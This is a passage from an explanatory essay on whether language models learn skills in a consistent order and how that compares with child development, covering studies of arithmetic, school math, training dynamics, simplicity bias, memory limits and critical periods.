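With a fixed threshold of 50%, both models learn translation at 40 billion tokens and arithmetic at 80 billion. If the threshold is instead 80% of a model's best score on each skill, the order differs between the two models, although their scores were identical for the first 80 billion tokens. The translation threshold is then about 78%, which both models reach at 100 billion tokens. The small model's arithmetic threshold is only 43%, which it reaches at 40 billion tokens, so it learns arithmetic first. The large model's arithmetic threshold is 72%, and it learns arithmetic last.

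The real models behave similarly. The study reports these correlations for 36 pairs of models:

| When a skill counts as learned | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| At 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| At 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The researchers prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach 80% of its own best score and still barely be able to do the task. That is a good reason for using them to judge when a skill becomes usable. But fixed thresholds can exaggerate the agreement between models, because all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. If two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders and never learn the rest, their rank correlation across all 100 tasks is still 0.86.

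The real orders are surely not random, since copying comes early in all of them. Still, the average correlation of 0.81 could partly reflect agreement about which tasks are too hard to learn. Calculating the correlation only on tasks that both models learned would separate this from agreement about the order of learning.

### School mathematics

Schools teach mathematics in an explicit order, which researchers can compare with the order a model learns it in. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) contains problems for 44 standards from the Common Core, the curriculum that 41 US states use. Each standard describes one skill for pupils to learn in a particular grade, from kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generated the problems in symbols, and GPT-4 turned them into word problems. GPT-4 then translated each word problem back into symbols, and the researchers discarded the problem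 if its answer had changed.

One study tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on 44 school math standards. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. After 57,000 steps, it did best at this and at two first-grade standards, both covering simple word problems with numbers up to 20. But around the middle of training, it also began to do well at a sixth-grade standard, evaluating powers such as squares and cubes. At the last checkpoint, it scored below 30% on 37 of the 44 standards, so this run provides little evidence about the order of most school skills.

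The researchers later studied Olmo models, which allowed a better comparison. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (Ai2, 2025) reports that the models learned many skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra. Their training text was not arranged by grade. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) reports that Pythia models pass through the same phases even when researchers reorder their training text.

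A correlation with a curriculum is not the same as a correlation with children's development. Children learn fractions after whole numbers partly because schools teach them in that order. There are also simpler explanations for the match:

- **Nested skills.** Solving an equation usually requires arithmetic.
- **Length.** Problems for older pupils tend to have more steps and longer answers, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.
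- **Frequency.** Small sums probably appear in ordinary text far more often than simultaneous equations do.

Pythia's early success with powers fits these explanations better than the idea that models learn skills in the same order as pupils. The square of a small number takes one step to calculate, and the answer appears often in text. Researchers could test this by predicting the order of learning from the number of steps, the length of the answer and the frequency of similar problems, and then checking whether adding school grade improves the prediction.

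Differences between fully trained models are also evidence against one fixed order for all skills. Mishra and colleagues tested two small models with almost the same overall score, Google's Gemma 7B (62%) and Microsoft's phi-2 (63%). On one fourth-grade standard in multi-digit arithmetic, Gemma scored 94% and phi-2 scored 22%. On another fourth-grade standard, comparing fractions, Gemma scored 19% and phi-2 scored 90%. Unless one of the models learned a skill and then lost it, they must have learned these two skills in opposite orders. Both skills are from the same grade, so the models could still have followed the same order from grade to grade.

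### Adding from left to right

A model may learn the digits of a sum in the opposite order from the one schools teach. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a transformer with about 11 million parameters on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Pupils learn to start with the units, because each column can carry into the next. The model learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It did so even when it had to write its answers with the units first, which should have made the school method easier. A billion-parameter Pythia model learned in the same order when the researchers trained it further on these sums.

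This happens because the first digit of the first number helps on its own to predict the thousands digit of the total. If the first number begins with 9, for example, the total is probably larger. The last digit of the first number doesn't help on its own to predict the total's last digit, because the other three numbers can make the total end in any digit with equal probability.

This changes once the model can tell how much the units column carries. If it carries nothing, the four units digits add up to less than 10, so when the first number ends in 8, the total must end in 8 or 9. Learning one digit of the answer therefore makes it possible to learn the next digit to the right.

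Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the backwards training answers with a random one. After 400,000 steps, the model got most of the other digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. With answers in the normal direction, the model either failed to learn the lower digits or learned them much later. This is unusually direct evidence that a model must learn one skill before another, which is the second of the six tests, but it comes from a small model trained on a single task.

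The researchers call the order non-human, but that description applies mainly to the written method. The model's answers behaved like estimates that became more precise during training, and children can also estimate sums before they can calculate them. Camilla Gilmore, Shannon McCarthy and Elizabeth Spelke (2007) found that five- and six-year-olds who had not yet learned to add large numbers could judge, more often than chance, whether 21 and 30 sweets together were more than 34. Children probably do this with a sense of approximate quantity present from infancy, whereas the model had only the statistics of digits.

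The order was different for other tasks. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, the model learned the digits of the answer from both ends at the same time. When comparing two numbers, it quickly learned to use the thousands digit, got worse at this while learning to recognize equal numbers, and then recovered. This is a U-shaped curve like the one for "went" and "goed".

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned the regularities of language before arithmetic, and treats language as the foundation for arithmetic. The order alone does not show that arithmetic depends on language, and small transformers have learned addition with a vocabulary of 15 symbols and no experience of language.

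### Reasoning after pretraining

Current models gain much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning in post-training, so the order in which skills appear during pretraining describes only part of their development. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied why this helps. They trained GPT-2 to multiply five-digit numbers, using some examples that showed the working and others that gave only the answer. They then switched to reinforcement learning at various checkpoints. These models did better than those that only continued to predict the next token. The same was true of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school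 mathematics.

Their mathematical analysis concerns parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so no single digit is informative. The task is easy when written out step by step, because each step requires only the previous result and the next digit. A model that has seen a few worked examples will sometimes write out these steps, and it is right more often when it does.

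An invented example shows how this can produce rapid improvement. Suppose a model writes out its working on 5% of attempts, and is right 90% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Each round of training makes the model match its own correct attempts, which multiplies the odds that it writes out its working by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

| Round | Attempts with working | Correct answers |
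|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% |
| 2 | 15% | 56% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% |
| 6 | 64% | 76% |
| 8 | 85% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% |

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, although the model never gets better at either method. This resembles Siegler's overlapping waves, in which children improve at addition partly by using their better strategies more often. It also fits the main finding of *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. If so, pretraining affects which skills post-training can strengthen.

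Mishra and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, improved some mathematical skills and weakened others. A ranking of skills based on the finished model could therefore differ from the order in which they first appeared.

There is also some evidence that a pretrained model trained on worked solutions can learn to solve problems before it memorizes the solutions, whereas in grokking memorization comes first. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, distinguish solving a training problem from reproducing its solution word for word. They find that a model's accuracy on the training problems before it starts to memorize their solutions predicts how well it will do on new problems.

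None of these studies ranks dozens of skills by when they improve during reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether post-training has its own regular order or abrupt transitions. Such a ranking is feasible, since *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters to study the effects of each phase, from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

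### Complex skills without a child's foundations

Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* that models acquire complex abilities without the simple ones on which children build. Babies show an early understanding of objects, number, space and other people, which psychologists call core knowledge, and later abilities develop from it. For example, a child who understands that spreading out a row of coins does not change their number has a basis for arithmetic. A language model does not learn in this order, because its training text mixes elementary and abstract material from the start.

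If a model's complex skills do not depend on simpler ones, that could explain two familiar weaknesses. Models sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at much harder ones, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. They can also fail on a slightly changed version of a problem they have just solved.

Luo and colleagues support this with tests of models that process both images and text. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which they say children develop at six or seven. It was very bad at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which children can do at about three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* describes a similar contrast from a mathematics professor's experience. Two models solved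 five of the six problems at a competition for the world's best high-school students, yet such models often made mistakes in basic logic.

These tests, like Piaget's tasks when researchers give them to chatbots, measure finished models, so they do not show the order in which the abilities developed. Newer models have also since surpassed the ones tested. A model may fail the perspective test because it reads images poorly, even if it can reason about viewpoints in text.

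The best reply to the objection is that simplicity depends on the learner. A three-year-old who has walked around many rooms can easily imagine a room from the other side, but most three-year-olds can't copy a random string of letters, which is easy for a language model. Models do build some complex skills on skills that are simpler for them. For example, induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, and learning the thousands digit makes it possible to learn the hundreds digit.

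Luo and colleagues concede that robust reasoning might be possible without human foundations, and that nothing in the architecture of current models prevents them from acquiring core knowledge. They also note that even many of Piaget's successors have abandoned distinct stages but still hold that complex abilities build on simple ones. Their objection is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models acquire skills in the order children do, but not against the claim that models acquire them in some consistent order.

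It may still be right about brittleness. In their study of addition, Zhao and colleagues added up to six clauses to school word problems, such as another group of customers who each buy some DVDs. All ten models they tested did worse as the problems got longer. But longer sums give any learner more chances to make mistakes.

Follow-up questions are a fairer test because they use the skill the model has just shown. In Mishra and colleagues' study, phi-2 multiplied two fractions correctly 57% of the time. It answered both the original problem and its follow-ups correctly only 8% of the time, often because it restarted the calculation instead of using its previous result. This is a weakness, but it does not show that the model lacks a foundation that children have.

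Luo and colleagues propose training models on thousands of simulated versions of experiments from developmental psychology, including Piaget's task of choosing how three miniature mountains look to a doll on the other side. Improvement only at judging views of mountains would prove little. If the training also made a model's arithmetic or physics more robust, and an equal amount of other simulated data did not, that would be good evidence that the missing foundations matter.

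## Why an order of learning arises at all

Language models of different sizes, trained on different texts, learn many of their skills in a similar order. This is only partly because some tasks are steps in others. For example, models learned to change a letter's case before they learned to form plurals, although forming a plural doesn't involve changing case. Psychologists who modelled child development with neural networks faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s, and proposed that a single gradual learning rule can produce a sequence of stages.

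### A network on the balance scale

One of their main examples was a task of Piaget's. A child looks at a beam with weights on one peg on each side of the pivot, and predicts which side will go down when the experimenter releases it. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by their distance from the pivot on each side, then compare the results. Siegler found that about 90% of the children he tested followed one of four rules:

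1. Compare only the weights.
2. Compare the weights, and use distance only if they are equal.
3. Always consider both, and guess if they point in different directions.
4. Multiply weight by distance.

Children up to about age 7 typically used Rule 1, and college students typically used Rule 3 or Rule 4. The same rules described children's answers in other tasks that combine two quantities, but a child who used Rule 3 in one task might use Rule 1 in another. This counts against a general stage that changes all of a child's thinking at once.

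*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes a small network that went through a similar progression. It had a separate input unit for each number of weights and each distance on each side, so it even had to learn that three is more than two. Training adjusted its connections to reduce the error in its answers. Its answers came to fit Rule 1, then Rule 2 and later Rule 3, although nobody had programmed any rules into it. McClelland and Jenkins suggested that the same learning principle might explain other developmental changes, including children's past-tense errors.

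The network learned about weight first largely because its training set contained many more problems in which only the weights differed, on the assumption that children have more experience with these. The network also had separate internal units for weight and distance, and McClelland and Jenkins describe this separation as critical.

### Whether the network jumped

A network's answers can fit one rule and then another without a sudden jump between them. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) repeated the simulations in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* and found no evidence of stage transitions in the network when they applied tests from catastrophe theory. Van der Maas and Molenaar had introduced these tests in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), and similar analyses of children's data had produced some evidence of transitions.

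Raijmakers and colleagues' second experiment tested whether such networks learn rules. The learner first has to choose objects by one feature, such as black rather than white, and the experimenter then changes which choice is correct. A learner who knows that colour matters should switch to white easily, but one who has memorised the correct objects must relearn every answer. They concluded that the networks had learned associations between particular objects and responses.

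In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) replied with a modified network. They added random variation to its processing and let it keep learning from its own answers during the test. The network then showed the same signs of a transition, including hysteresis, that Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas had found in 314 children aged 6 to 10.

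To test for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas gave the children problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Only 7 children showed hysteresis, meaning that they started using distance at one difference and stopped at a smaller one. Another 26 started partway through and never stopped, but 9 did the same in a control series in which only the shade of the weights changed.

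Learning during the test can produce this lag without a jump. When the network correctly answers a problem with a large difference in distance, it adjusts its connections towards that answer, so it continues to use distance as the difference shrinks. If the learner changes during the test, hysteresis is weaker evidence of a discontinuity than van der Maas and Molenaar supposed. With language models, researchers can avoid this problem by giving each test item separately to a fixed checkpoint.

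Schapiro and McClelland also point out that children are more likely to follow an advanced rule when the two sides of the beam differ more, which suggests graded knowledge. However, a few children changed more than the network did. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) report in *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena* that networks that add units as they learn fit the children's data better than earlier models did.

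### Strong patterns first

These simulations showed that gradual learning can produce a sequence, but they did not show what determines its order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived an answer for deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. Two layers of weights in such a network can compute only what one layer can, but they learn differently.

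The training data contain patterns, each of which links a group of inputs to a group of outputs. A pattern's strength, s, is greater when it covers more examples and is more consistent. Let a and b be the sizes of the weights that carry a pattern through the first and second layers. The network has fully learned the pattern when ab = s, and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

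where τ is a time constant. Each weight's growth depends on the other because the signal has to pass through both. If the two start equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The result is an S-shaped curve. Starting from a small value u₀, the product reaches half of s at time

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

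The table shows the times for three patterns when τ is 1 and u₀ is 0.001.

| Strength of the pattern | 10% of full strength | 50% | 90% | 50% in a one-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 0.69 |

At time 1.31, the two-layer network has learned 90% of the strongest pattern but only about 9% of the second and 1% of the third. In a one-layer network, each pattern grows at a rate proportional to its remaining error, so all three reach half strength at the same time.

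The transitions look more abrupt if the weights start smaller. With u₀ a thousand times smaller, the weakest pattern reaches half strength at time 6.91, twice as late as before, but still rises from 10% to 90% in 2.20 units of time. Both curves are smooth, so neither would pass a strict test for discontinuity.

In this solution, the patterns also grow independently and in parallel from the start, although the weaker ones are too small to notice at first.

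The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed it closely, and so did a network with a nonlinear response. Saxe and colleagues caution that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

### Broad categories before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied this result to how children learn about kinds of things. A slightly extended version of the paper's example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. The strengths of the patterns follow from this list of properties.

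| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength | Contribution to "a canary can fly" | Contribution to "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0 |

The network learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon, because the broader distinction affects more items and properties. In between, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 and then falls to 0, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. This error arises because the network learns that animals are more likely than plants to fly before it learns which animals do. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never makes such temporary errors.

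Children show both effects. They sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, for example, that worms have bones. McClelland and Jenkins describe a 1979 study by Frank Keil, who asked children which statements made sense. Some accepted "The rock is asleep" but not "The rock is an hour long". These children distinguished objects from events but did not yet apply the finer distinction between living and non-living things.

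Children seem to learn names in a different order, since they learn "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming comes later than the distinctions babies make before they can talk, and that some names are more common. They also show that middle-level categories can come first if they differ enough from one another. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because it allows either order. A strict test would measure how strong the patterns in children's experience are before looking at the order in which children learn them.

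### From simple solutions to complex ones

Deep linear networks show one case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a general account, in which a solution is simpler if it needs fewer units. A unit may be a neuron or an attention head, depending on the network.

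A large network can behave like a smaller one if some of its units duplicate others or contribute nothing. The best solution for the smaller network is usually a saddle for the larger one, meaning a point where the loss is level but falls in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. Progress slows when training passes close to a saddle. Then another unit begins to contribute, the loss falls quickly, and the network approaches the next saddle.

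In linear networks, the delays between these steps come from differences in the strengths of the patterns. In simplified attention models, they come from the random starting weights, because a head that starts slightly ahead grows much faster. Suppose each head has a weight that grows at a rate equal to the square of that weight. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is at about 0.04.

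Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention models. Adding heads to the attention models shortened their plateaus, but widening the linear networks had little effect.

Saddles do not make stages inevitable. Networks with large random starting weights generally learn without clear plateaus, and some types of neuron probably do not produce the full sequence of saddles. The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best way for a common type of deep network to leave its first saddle is also a simple one, but they suggest rather than prove that further saddles follow.

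A preference for simplicity can also follow from compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and to describe the data given that rule. As in the free energy formula from singular learning theory, a more complex rule becomes worthwhile only when there are enough data for it to save more bits in describing the data than it adds in describing the rule. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks given more data moved through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

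### The training algorithm can reverse the order

The order depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer training algorithm that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon makes the different components of each weight update about equally large, so strong patterns no longer dominate.

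In a deep linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, and the weakest finish first because they have the least distance to cover. Under gradient descent, the strongest finish first. With this version of Muon, the time a pattern takes is proportional to the square root of its strength, so patterns with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 finish at times in the ratio 1 to 1.4 to 2.

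The order of learning can also affect what a network ends up learning. In one experiment, networks had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, all expressing the same simple task, but saw only some of the pairings in training. The network trained with gradient descent also answered correctly on the unseen pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon got only the training pairings right. Learning one thing at a time seems to have helped the first network find what the formats had in common. But when Dragutinović and colleagues made a misleading feature strong enough, a network trained with gradient descent learned that feature first and did worse than one trained with Muon.

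These experiments used small networks, so they do not show that a language model trained with Muon would learn facts before grammar. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text with different algorithms and comparing the order in which they learn skills.

### Skills in order of usefulness

A different explanation treats a model's knowledge as a large collection of separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these skills quanta and make three assumptions. A model has either learned a quantum or not, it learns the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which predictions need them follows a power law:

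pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where pₖ is the share of predictions that need the quantum ranked k. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, rare ones take much longer. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times as long. Each causes a sudden drop in loss on some examples, which the average conceals.

Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed this power law. In each task, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order from most to least frequent. Loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

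The evidence from language models is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, some tokens became predictable suddenly at a certain size, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting such a token requires several quanta. This is possible, but any gradual improvement could be the sum of hidden jumps, so researchers can test the theory only if they can identify the quanta independently.

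*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes another possibility, a "domino" model in which one skill begins to improve when the previous one is complete. The domino model predicts that loss falls at the same rate with model size as with training steps, which fits published results somewhat better than the quantisation model does. The paper does not claim that the domino model fully explains these results.

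### Prerequisites and competition

The quantisation model typically treats skills as independent, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out. But some skills make others easier. A network that has learned to square a number can calculate x⁸ by squaring three times, which is probably easier than learning the eighth power directly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, include both effects in one formula:

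T ∝ κ/p

Here T is the time needed to learn a skill, p is how often examples require it, and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning a useful component lowers κ for the skills that build on it.

They tested this on tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. Given 64 independent tasks of equal complexity, networks learned the more frequent ones earlier (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). They then built composite tasks whose answers depended on a simpler task. When the composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as the simple ones, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When they were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently without using the simpler task's answer.

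A simple skill can therefore help with a harder one without being necessary for it. When language models learn a component before the whole, it may be because the component is more common in the text. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural language, where the separate skills are also much less clear.

A skill may also come late because other skills interfere with learning it. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, argue that common surface patterns, such as punctuation in computer code, can delay the learning of more distant relations, such as where a program defined a variable. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens, and the training signal for each token is proportional to its share. If the head's score for the variable is 5 below its score for an equals sign, the variable gets less than 1% of the attention, so the head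 learns almost nothing about it.

In a small transformer trained on artificial code, attention first went mostly to symbols such as the equals sign. Accuracy rose quickly once attention to the relevant variables increased. The surface patterns had delayed this improvement, although the sequence would look as if the model had to learn them before meaning.

### An experiment to separate the causes

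Frequency, complexity, dependence and competition can all produce the same order, so researchers have to change them separately. They could train small models on text that includes an invented language with two classes of nouns. Under rule A, an adjective's ending shows the class of its noun. Under rule C, a verb's ending shows whether its subject and object belong to the same class. Rule C is more complex, and a model that has learned the noun classes from rule A should learn it more easily.

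| If this cause dominates | A and C equally frequent | C ten times as frequent | A removed from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Learned together | C first | No effect on C |
| Complexity | A first | C first only if it is less than ten times as hard | No effect on C |
| Dependence | A first | A first | C later or never |
| Competition | The stronger pattern first | C first, with A delayed | C sooner |

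The last column is the most informative, because dependence and competition predict opposite results. Researchers would also need to remove an unrelated rule that is as common as A, in case removing any rule helps the model learn C by leaving more text for it. They should record the whole learning curve for each rule over many seeds, and disable the parts of the model that handle noun classes to check whether the model uses them to apply C.

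A simpler version could work with children, since psychologists already teach them small artificial languages. If changing the frequencies reversed the order of learning in both children and models, frequency would be a common cause of that order. Children and models could still differ in how they learn from each example.

### A shared order without a shared mechanism

Many networks trained by gradient descent learn strong, simple patterns first. If children also learn such patterns first, a match in order is only weak evidence that networks and children learn by the same mechanism. For example, the match might have a 90% chance if they share a mechanism and an 80% chance if they only respond to the same regularities. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a shared mechanism only from 50% to 53%. If the match had only a 10% chance without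 a shared mechanism, the probability would rise to 90%.

The argument has exceptions, since one-layer networks and simplified Muon do not learn the strongest patterns first. The tendency also appears without gradient descent. The ideal compressor moves from simple rules to complex ones, and a program that only counts words needs more text to estimate rare sequences than common ones. Because these learners work very differently inside, a similar order of learning is even weaker evidence of a similar mechanism.

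A defender of the parallel can reply that the common principle is what matters. The same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit, and it explains something about both even though they are made of different things. McClelland and Jenkins made this kind of claim when they attributed several developmental changes to one learning principle. Their claim did not require children's brains to resemble their network in detail.

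This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The parallel would then concern how learners respond to the structure of their experience, and it would predict that learners with different experience learn in different orders. That fits the results for concrete nouns, which may be strong patterns only for a learner that sees and handles the objects. But the principle would be too flexible if researchers decided which patterns were strong only after seeing what each learner acquired first.

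Researchers could test the deep linear theory more strictly by using recordings from children's homes to estimate how strongly objects and properties go together, then predicting which distinctions children will learn first and which false beliefs they will temporarily hold. Correctly predicting a false belief, such as that salmon can fly, would be better evidence for the theory than another match in the order of learning, because many learners that start with common patterns would never make that error.

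## Maturation, critical periods and the order of the input

Theories of why networks learn in a certain order mostly assume that the learner's capacities stay the same. A child's memory, processing speed and body all change during learning, and the child hears speech in a meaningful order from people who respond. A standard language model has a fixed architecture and usually trains on shuffled text.

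Researchers have tried to remove some of these differences by limiting a model's memory, making its weights harder to change, or sorting its training text.

### Starting small

In the best-known attempt, *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), the American cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language. Such a network processes one word at a time, and its only record of earlier words is its previous internal state. The language had subject-verb agreement and nested relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls".

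When the network trained on the whole language from the start, it failed. It sometimes got the main verb right after a long interruption but then produced errors like "the girl chase", where subject and verb are side by side. Elman found two ways to make it succeed:

- **Staged input.** The network first trained only on simple sentences. The share of complex sentences then rose to a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally all.
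- **Growing memory.** The network trained on the whole language throughout, but at first Elman erased its internal state after every third or fourth word. He widened this window in steps and finally stopped erasing. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the later phases went quickly.

Elman thought limiting the network's memory was closer to childhood than staging its input, because children hear every kind of sentence from the beginning. A short memory has much the same effect as staged input, since the network can learn only from relations that fit within that memory.

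This result agrees with the "less is more" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed to explain why people who start learning a language as children end up better at it than those who start as adults. Suppose that a word has three meaningful parts and describes a scene with three relevant features. Three things can form seven groups, so an adult who takes in everything faces 49 ways to pair a group of parts with a group of features. A child who retains one part and one feature has only one possible pairing. It may be wrong, but over many occasions the right pairings will recur most often.

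Later simulations contradicted Elman's. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found that similar networks could learn such languages without simplified input, and that delaying the complex sentences often made learning worse. In a fuller 1999 account, they reported that the disadvantage of delaying them grew when the language was made more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. If only dogs bark, for example, the verb "bark" gives a clue to its subject even when a long clause separates them, so complex sentences are easier to learn from.

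Elman had repeated both his failure and his success with several architectures and settings, so the original result was not due to a single unlucky run. He also knew of problems that networks learn best with all the data from the start. Starting small can evidently help some networks that would otherwise fail, but networks do not generally need it to learn grammar.

### Memory that grows or fades

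Transformers learn grammar well with perfect memory of everything in their context window. This seems to count against "less is more", but most transformers train on far more text than a child hears. Two studies from 2025 tested memory limits in models trained on less text.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, trained small GPT-2 models on 5 million words of child-directed speech. They reduced the attention that each word gave to distant words, using a penalty proportional to distance. The size of the penalty in training pass t was

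mₜ = m₀ · rᵗ

where m₀ is the starting penalty and r is less than 1. With r = 0.6, only about 8% of the penalty is left after five passes. The test was Zorro, a set of minimal pairs in vocabulary that children know.

| Grammar tested | No memory limit | Growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 areas | 56.5% | 62.2% |
| Words such as "any" and "ever" | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Fillers and gaps, as in "Who did she see?" | 72.1% | 93.6% |
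| Subject-verb agreement | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 73.3% | 43.1% |

A fixed memory limit barely helped, averaging 56.8%. Memory that grew in equal steps scored 61.6%, almost as high as the exponential version, so the humanlike shape of the growth curve mattered little. The gain was similar for models trained on Wikipedia.

Results were very uneven despite the higher average. Neither model learned subject-verb agreement at all, and with growing memory, accuracy on ellipsis fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Such large gains and losses may mean that the memory limit changed which shortcuts the models used, as well as how much grammar they learned.

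In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) gave transformers a memory that faded with distance but did not change during training. When the fading began immediately, the models did slightly worse and made many spelling errors, apparently because the fading disrupted words that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Human memory keeps the last few words almost intact, so Thamma and Heilbron added a buffer of ten tokens, or about seven words, before the fading began.

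With the buffer, fading memory improved learning. It lowered the models' loss by 0.0135 after training on 10 million words and by 0.0207 after training on 100 million, and it raised their BLiMP scores by 1.04 and 2.30 percentage points. The change in loss was about as large as the usual difference between two random seeds, but it was consistent across comparisons of models with the same seed.

Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation for the benefit of fading memory is that most grammatical relations are between nearby words. Fading memory builds this fact into the model, whereas a model with perfect memory has to learn it from data. They expect the benefit to shrink at the scale of modern pretraining. The result supports a modest version of "less is more", in which a limited memory helps when data are scarce. It does not show that starting with an immature memory helps, because the model's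 memory did not improve during training.

### Early damage that lasts

A critical period is a time in development when experience has effects that later experience cannot fully reverse. For example, cataracts in infancy can permanently weaken a child's sight, even if surgeons later remove them. The usual explanation is that the brain becomes less plastic, or less able to change, as it matures.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar effect in networks with no biological clock. They trained a network to recognize objects in small images, which they blurred at first, then continued with sharp images for 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times the normal rate. Blurring the images for 40 passes did the most harm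 when it began around pass 30 and little or none when it began late in training. This dependence on timing resembled results from kittens deprived of vision in one eye for 10 to 12 days.

How well the networks recovered depended on the kind of disturbance. Those first trained on upside-down images recovered quickly. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them, probably because a network learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail, but learns nothing about images from noise.

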